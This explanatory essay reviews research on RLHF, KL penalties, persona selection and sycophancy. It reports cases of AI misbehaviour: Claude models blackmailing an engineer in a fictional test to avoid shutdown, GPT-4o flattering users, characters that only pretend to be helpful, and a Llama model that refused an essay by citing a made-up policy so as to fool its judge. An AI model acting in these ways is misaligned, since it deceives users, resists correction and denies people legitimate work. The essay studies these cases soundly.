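The router, which selects the character, matters most for RLHF. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch characters until it finds one that holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters has that aim. Each answer could plausibly come from a person, so someone reading the answers individually would see only imitation, even though approval determined which one the model gave. Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty. A model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could play a knowledgeable character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though no character lies.

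One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect text the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. The researchers wrote a user message asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if a coin landed heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model still favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model gave the two results about even odds.

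A pure text predictor would not favor one task over another, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's dialogue. The shoggoth view attributes the preference for some tasks to the model itself, while the operating system view holds that the Assistant's traits have spread into everything the model writes. Post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside conversations, which is evidence against the shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file.

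*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 forum essay, objects to relying on this theory for future systems. It accepts that human concepts such as "helpful" are easy to select for, but calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the theory will hold for future systems, since much more reinforcement learning might teach a model to pursue goals without using any character.

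### How much reinforcement learning adds

Steven Byrnes's 2026 essay on imitative learning gives a reason to think that this hasn't happened yet. The essay is mainly about training on checkable tasks, and Byrnes thinks RLHF makes models nicer rather than more capable. He grants that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is important, but he considers imitation far more important.

He illustrates the difference by counting bits of selection, where each bit doubles the probability of success. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. The second step is a factor of 900, or about 10 bits. He credits imitation with 322 bits, which implies that a model producing random output would succeed about once in $10^{100}$ tries:

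$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}}\approx 322,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.001}\approx 10$$

The second step could take as little as 5.9 nats of KL divergence, so in this example a model can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding while staying fairly close to its reference policy.

Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so the reward doesn't keep the reasoning readable. If reward mainly determined what models write, one would expect the reasoning to drift toward gibberish. It has become odd in places but is still mostly intelligible, which is decent evidence that reinforcement learning hasn't totally transformed the models. As a commenter pointed out, though, this doesn't rule out large changes in how a model decides what to write, because human experts take notes in plain language even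 though they have insights they can't put into words.

The main reply to Byrnes is that a few bits can settle a model's goals, and the persona selection model makes that reply more precise. Ten bits are enough to pick one character out of about a thousand equally likely ones. Pretraining may have supplied everything those characters know, but the last ten bits determine which one the user talks to. A count that favors imitation by 322 to 10 is therefore good evidence of where a model's abilities come from, but poor evidence of where its character comes from.

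Byrnes himself doesn't find the count reassuring. He expects models that gain capabilities through reinforcement learning to pursue high scores ruthlessly, and models that gain them through imitation to behave within the human range, with all its faults. His example of the latter is Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he says had no reinforcement learning. Sydney was badly misaligned in 2023, but it "had a very human flavor of craziness". He thinks more reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness that a model inherits from people. He argues that if models are still mostly imitators and already cheat in ways typical of reinforcement learning, that is a bad sign for models trained with much more of it.

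Nobody in the discussion could say how fast the dilution happens. Byrnes said he couldn't derive a limit from first principles. A commenter thought the outcome might be a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or an eager human-like character with some ruthless instincts that it wouldn't endorse on reflection.

A reader of the forum copy of *The Persona Selection Model* suggested another way this could happen, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, training on long tasks gradually distorts the helpful, honest character rather than replacing it. The model still thinks of itself as honest, but its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient phrasing, and later lies that help finish the job. Such a model could describe itself in the same words throughout.

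### Predicting people and resembling them

The word "imitator" may be misleading. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text is a different task from being human, and a harder one. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting them has to factor the number, which can be enormously harder. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model predicting the report has to work out the result in advance.

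Yudkowsky compares a system trained to predict human text to an actress who knows somebody so well that she can play the person's mistakes without having to be equally prone to them. He concludes that it would be surprising if such a system ended up thinking the way people do.

Commenters mostly accepted that human ability sets no ceiling on the training task. Some objected that the title describes what the trained models are, while the argument only covers what they are trained to do. A model that can't factor large numbers does badly at predicting text that contains their factors. This objection seems right, but it isn't enough to defend a strong version of the imitation view. The actress and the character produce the same lines as long as the play resembles earlier plays. If training rewards her for something else, or puts her in a scene that no person has been in, the similarity between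 her past lines and a person's is a less reliable guide to what she will say.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), identify another gap between prediction and imitation. Pretraining penalizes a model for failing to expect what people write, but hardly at all for writing things that people wouldn't. In terms of KL divergence, with $H$ for the distribution of human text and $M$ for the model's, pretraining reduces $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$. Suppose a model writes perfectly human text 90% of the time and a kind of nonsense that no human would ever write the other 10%. Then

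$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)=\log\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.1\text{ nats},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H)=\infty$$

By the first measure, this is an excellent model. Human approval pushes more in the second direction, because raters see what the model writes and can mark down nonsense. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that RLHF might even make a model safer by narrowing its output. The KL penalty doesn't have this effect, because it measures distance from the whole reference policy, including its inhuman parts. Approval can therefore make an assistant more like a person than the model it started from, which is missed when RLHF is described as pulling a human imitator away from humanity.

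### Helpful, or pretending to be

Hubinger and colleagues also examine the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a model that still predicts text, but on the assumption that the text meets some condition, much as in the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. Their main worry is that it is very hard to know whether a given model fits this description or has become something else, such as an agent. Even if it fits, developers may not be able to control which condition they impose. Training for helpfulness might yield predictions of what a very helpful AI would write, or of what "an AI pretending to be helpful" would write. Similarly, a reward for beautiful pictures could select for beauty or for an artist who tries to flatter the judge.

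If both characters give the same answers in training, they earn the same reward. If training works like conditioning, their relative odds then stay where the prior put them, at any setting of $\beta$. A sincere character favored by 99 to 1 before training would still be favored by 99 to 1 afterwards. A small difference in reward could change that. Suppose the pretender flatters slightly better and wins 52.5% of comparisons. At InstructGPT's $\beta$, that edge multiplies its odds by about 150, which makes it the more likely of the two.

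Nobody has measured such odds in a real model, and the example assumes that the pretender exists as a ready-made character. The argument still shows why the penalty can't rule out the pretender. When two characters earn the same reward, which one the model plays depends on what it learned earlier, including what it read about AI.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. They added synthetic news reports, stories and papers to the data of two others, making up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. They gave each base model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The table shows how often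 the models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Matching questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Perhaps it had learned to recognize misbehaviour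 more clearly, which made it easier to train away.

Choosing between two printed options is very different from acting. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents. They did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On Tice's questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. In realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document scored as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On tests of the models as agents, average scores didn't differ significantly.

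OpenAI's results also fit poorly with a simple version of Byrnes's dilution argument. The reinforcement learning included no safety training, but alignment scores in conversation rose during training, except on a test of blackmail. The runs were much smaller than the ones Byrnes worries about, so the results don't refute his argument.

Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down, and attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. On this account, when the model was given a dramatic story and a set of tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved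 considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The two companies' results may disagree partly because this training rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions.

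They also found that training on an AI's reasons reduced misbehaviour more than training on its actions alone. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. This fits the persona selection model, since a thoughtful explanation is compatible with fewer characters than a bare refusal is. Anthropic reports a similar benefit from training on documents about a model's specification before fine-tuning. The benefit appeared at every amount of fine-tuning data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

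### Two percent of the examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training overrides such a prior. They invented a shipping office in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

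Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. Baines and colleagues call the effect of midtraining brittle, and it is for a developer who hopes to rely on it, but it is also roughly what conditioning would predict. The prior determines the outcome when later training favors neither motive, but even slightly one-sided training can override it. If each of the 164 examples favors the profit motive by a factor of only 1.1, together they multiply its odds by about six million, and the other 8,028 are no evidence either way.

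The two versions of the model were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often, although one had mostly stopped following it.

A further experiment fits the conditioning picture less well. Using a Gemma 4 model, Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on cases where both rules earned the same reward. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning, and it came to prefer the cheapest crew. Equal rewards should not have shifted the model toward either rule, but it probably shifted because the charter was harder to apply. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while the charter has seven clauses, so a model trying to follow it makes more mistakes and earns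 less reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor one motive over another even when its designers reward both equally.

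## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and the reward behind it

People often agree out of politeness, so a model trained on human text should learn to do the same. People also like being agreed with, so a reward based on their approval should favor agreement. This makes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a good trait for comparing the influence of the prior and the reward.

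### Agreement before any reward

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models match a user's stated opinion. In each test prompt, a user describes herself, states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. In one prompt, Alice, a language researcher, says her field has made remarkable progress and asks whether most recent work in it is on the wrong track. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. Larger models matched it much more often, even with no RLHF, and a thousand steps of RLHF changed the rate by less than 5%.

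A 2023 forum post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports a different result for OpenAI's models. Two base models sided with the user about 54% of the time, and a commenter got 57% from the GPT-4 base model. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised tuning alone could evidently produce this behavior.

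Perez explained that his prompt didn't tell base models what kind of assistant was answering. The score therefore reflects which kinds of assistant a model predicts, which could easily vary with the pretraining text.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran Perez's test on three open models at each stage of training. They also asked the models for personal advice and measured how often the answers comforted the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

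| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

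A third test measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Base models did so most often, in 59% to 78% of cases.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. That seems right for advice. For opinions, this comparison understates the effect of preference training, because a neutral model would already score 50%. DPO cut how often Tülu disagreed with the user from 15.2% to 8.0%, about as large a change in log-odds as SFT made. Olmo's sycophancy rose most in its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which didn't reward rater approval.

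These results also conflict somewhat with the earlier finding that Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. How much a training stage contributes to sycophancy evidently depends on the test. Larger assistants wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the imitated sycophancy may have originated in their reward training, as with the neutrality that Llama learned from GPT-3.5.

### What raters prefer

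*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user objected to a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

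Even a 6-point advantage could matter. If flattering answers win 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, flattery rises from 30% of the reference policy's answers to 83% of the optimal policy's.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model (a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed the user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The preference model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure probably also reflects a tendency to score detailed answers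 higher.

Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, including repeating a user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work they liked, though it already did both when that training began.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The gap was slightly smaller in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers, and almost zero in the Community Alignment dataset. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right. But when users made invalid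 moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

Who rates the answers may explain part of that difference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person shares the prompt's mistakes. A user who clicks thumbs-up in a chat app may share them, unlike the raters in Sharma's misconception test, who didn't hold the misconceptions they were judging.

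### What OpenAI changed in the reward

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published within days, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

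The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

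The first account describes the ratings as a regular part of training, but the second says the update introduced a reward based on them. Ryan Lowe, one of InstructGPT's authors, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. In remarks collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI did not say whether it used a KL penalty, and it did not publish the weights, the KL coefficient or the reference policy, so outsiders can't tell whether a weaker penalty played any part. The log-odds formula shows that the change OpenAI describes could have been enough to cause the flattery without a weaker penalty.

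Suppose the reference policy gives an over-agreeable answer 30% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the primary reward scores such answers 0.2 points below frank ones. (These numbers are invented.) The reward then lowers the log-odds of over-agreeing by 2 nats, and the optimal policy over-agrees only 5.5% of the time. Now add a user-ratings reward that favors agreement by 0.5 points, and give it 30% of the total weight. The combined gap is

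$$0.7\times(-0.2)+0.3\times 0.5=+0.01$$

The two signals nearly cancel, and over-agreeable answers rise to 32%, about six times as common as before. The KL penalty would not discourage this change, because on this trait the new policy is 0.001 nats from the reference policy, while the better-behaved one was 0.19 nats away. If the primary reward had been suppressing a habit the model already had, the update moved the model partly back toward the reference policy. Yang's results make that plausible, but they concern much smaller models, and OpenAI hasn't released stage-by-stage figures for GPT-4o.

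Meta ran a similar experiment and published its weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji from users. They added it to Meta's helpfulness and safety rewards and used a KL penalty:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
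| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, whatever the user typed. Its tone also became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score dropped by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower weight. The penalty didn't prevent any of this, though "bye" remained uncommon overall.

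Changing the reward doesn't always change a model's behavior much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, models trained under the emphasizing instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained under the suppressing ones. The gap was still growing when training stopped.

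### Tests that shared the reward's blind spot

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over its testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

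The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly tested whether the model had become better at earning the same approval that training rewarded. A live test works better when it measures something the reward does not. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on social chatbots, a reward model trained on user traffic preferred one new version in more than 70% of comparisons. But engagement fell in the live test, and the developers recognized that they had overfitted to the reward.

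By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The quick improvement from the prompt change suggests that the update had made flattery the default without removing the model's ability to answer more frankly.

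OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI also planned to remedy the problem with more personalization, which can itself increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment did not change any model's reward. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

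### A reward for goblins

OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, and one of these, "Nerdy", later caused ChatGPT to habitually mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response almost 80 times that of all other responses.

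The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this. OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher, which nobody had intended.

Flattery and goblins started from very different priors. A small push of $\delta$ nats changes a trait's probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is its prior probability. Shapira and colleagues derive the same dependence on $p(1-p)$ for sycophancy. The 175% rise in "goblin" corresponds to a push of about 1 nat, which would take the word from 1 answer in 10,000 to fewer than 3 in 10,000, but would take flattery from 30% of answers to 54%. OpenAI saw the first rise in goblins and didn't find it especially alarming.

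A rare habit needs a stronger or more persistent reward to become common. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a test in which researchers added half a standard deviation of reward to any answer containing the word "absolutely". The models ended up using the word in nearly every answer.

Imitation also helped spread the talk of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became demonstrations for later models, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning creatures to its coding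 tool, Codex.

Reusing outputs in this way lets small increases accumulate. If each of three generations adds 1 nat to the log-odds of a goblin, the odds rise about twentyfold in total. A KL penalty measured from each generation's own SFT model would not penalize the goblins it had already learned from the demonstrations.

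## Training with the KL penalty weakened or removed

Experiments that vary only the KL coefficient are better evidence of what a weaker KL penalty does than the GPT-4o episode, which did not settle the question. Several recent experiments of this kind use a judge's opinion as the reward.

Many developers now leave the penalty out, mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, while Kimi K2 was trained with the penalty for stability. The argument for dropping it is that it slows learning and ties the model to a starting point that training is supposed to improve on. A program that compares two numbers is also much harder to exploit than a reward model. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter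 Qwen model on school mathematics with such a program, it reached 52% accuracy without the penalty and 44% with it. They warn that leaving the penalty out is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model judge.

### Five penalty weights and one judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that riskier case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao, they replaced human raters with a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores. The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

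They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant to score well with the 14-billion-parameter judge, in separate runs of up to 1,200 steps with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluations by gpt-oss-120b indicated that all five models ended up hacking the reward in much the same way. With no KL penalty, larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline that followed, but none prevented it.

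Liu and colleagues write that the models earned high rewards from the training judge when the KL penalty's weight was "larger than 0.01", but they probably meant smaller weights. A heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach, and in their main experiments most models trained with no penalty reached the judge's top score of 9. If they did mean smaller weights, the heavier penalties kept the training judge's scores down without protecting the quality those scores were meant to measure.

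A weight of 0.1 sounds substantial, but the training algorithm makes it weaker than it looks. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) draws several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and rescales their scores before using them:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

An answer one standard deviation above its group's average therefore counts as one point, however small the original difference was. At a weight of 0.1, one point can offset about 10 nats of divergence. If the eight scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the weight acts like a $\beta$ of 0.05 on the judge's scale. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the weight acts like a $\beta$ of 0.01. The penalty weakens as the model settles into a habit, which is when a developer would most want it.

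### An invented rule against essays

The hacked answers that Liu and colleagues describe come from different runs, which had no KL penalty and used judges that reasoned before scoring. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The trained Llama refused, claiming platform policy didn't allow it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and quoted a made-up policy that specifically banned 350-word essays.

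gpt-oss-120b considered this, concluded that the policy did forbid the essay, and gave the answer a 9. Its instructions already told it to mark down answers designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

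This is about as close to an approval maximizer as any published example. An assistant might write the opening refusal, but no helpful person would follow it with a forged rulebook and a favorable review of himself. The strategy became common only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter run might have missed it. This experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented it, because the comparison of KL weights used a judge that didn't reason.

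The two kinds of judge had also agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well beforehand. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind these answers had an agreement of 0.86, almost the same as the 14-billion-parameter judge. Agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of what a model will learn when it trains against a judge for a thousand steps.

### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

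Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Training maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ stands for the parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this formula refers to a reference policy.

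Penalizing the gradient is based on the idea that a hacked reward is usually a narrow peak. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of some odd brackets, but a far lower score if one bracket is missing. Real quality seldom depends on a single bracket, so a score that changes this sharply is probably a mistake. The penalty steers training toward broad plateaus, where nearby answers get similar scores. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions, but text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a reward could be wrong across a whole plateau. Flattery may well be an example, since a compliment pleases people in almost any wording.

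They tested the method on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano comparing the answers with reference answers, and on school mathematics, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The figures are win rates for instructions and true accuracy for mathematics, in percent:

| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
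| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without any penalty, the larger mathematics model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The models learned to exploit the judge with many brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the larger model's accuracy rose to 55.5%. The gradient penalty did best in every case.

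The KL penalty helped a lot in this study and not at all in Liu's. The algorithm may explain part of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their penalty didn't weaken as answers became alike. The exploits may also have differed. A model that starts out writing sensible mathematics rarely writes invented tags, so the KL term penalizes them heavily.

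The instruction results also complicate Gao's finding that the penalty works like early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still improved the results.

### Moving the reference policy

A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. On paper, this is just a slow way of lowering $\beta$. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $i$ rounds

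$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimal policy for a coefficient of $\beta/i$. In the example with three answers about career ideas, one round at $\beta=1$ takes the flattering answer C from 1% to 11.9%. A second round, starting from there, takes it to 58.7%, exactly the figure for a single run at $\beta=0.5$.

In practice, resets and lowering $\beta$ aren't equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed $\beta$ matched this, and lowering $\beta$ on a schedule that should have led to the same optimum did better than a fixed value but still fell short. Resets also did clearly better for two of the other models and made no real difference for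 the last.

Their explanation is that training keeps moving into flatter regions after the reward has stopped rising, and that each reset then starts from a place where the reward model is more accurate. They did find that the gradient and the reward model's error fell together late in each round. Resets also take many more training steps. Whatever the mechanism, the result shows that two runs with the same theoretical optimum can produce models of very different quality, so $\beta$ and the reference policy don't determine the outcome by themselves.

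### Hedging without a reference policy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the explicit KL penalty and change the reward instead. They assume the true rewards could differ from the reward model's scores by up to $\delta$ points in total for each prompt. They look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the true rewards.

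In the three-answer example, where A, B and C score 0, 1 and 3, the solution gives C every time for any $\delta$ up to 2. With $\delta=4$, it gives C 75% of the time and B 25%. It never gives A in either case, although the reference policy does 70% of the time, because the prior doesn't appear in the problem. The method can spread probability across high-scoring answers, but it doesn't favor the answers people usually write.

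Training without a KL penalty still starts from an ordinary language model and samples from it. Wang and colleagues report that the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with their method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Uncertainty about the reward can therefore produce a mild result without an explicit penalty for distance from the starting model. Another approach is to make the judge harder to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in mathematics experiments, accuracy peaked early and then fell when the model was trained directly against a language model judge. With debate, accuracy leveled off at a higher value, recovering about 45% of the gap between the peak reached with the judge and the peak reached with the true answers.

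### Losing answers at almost no charge

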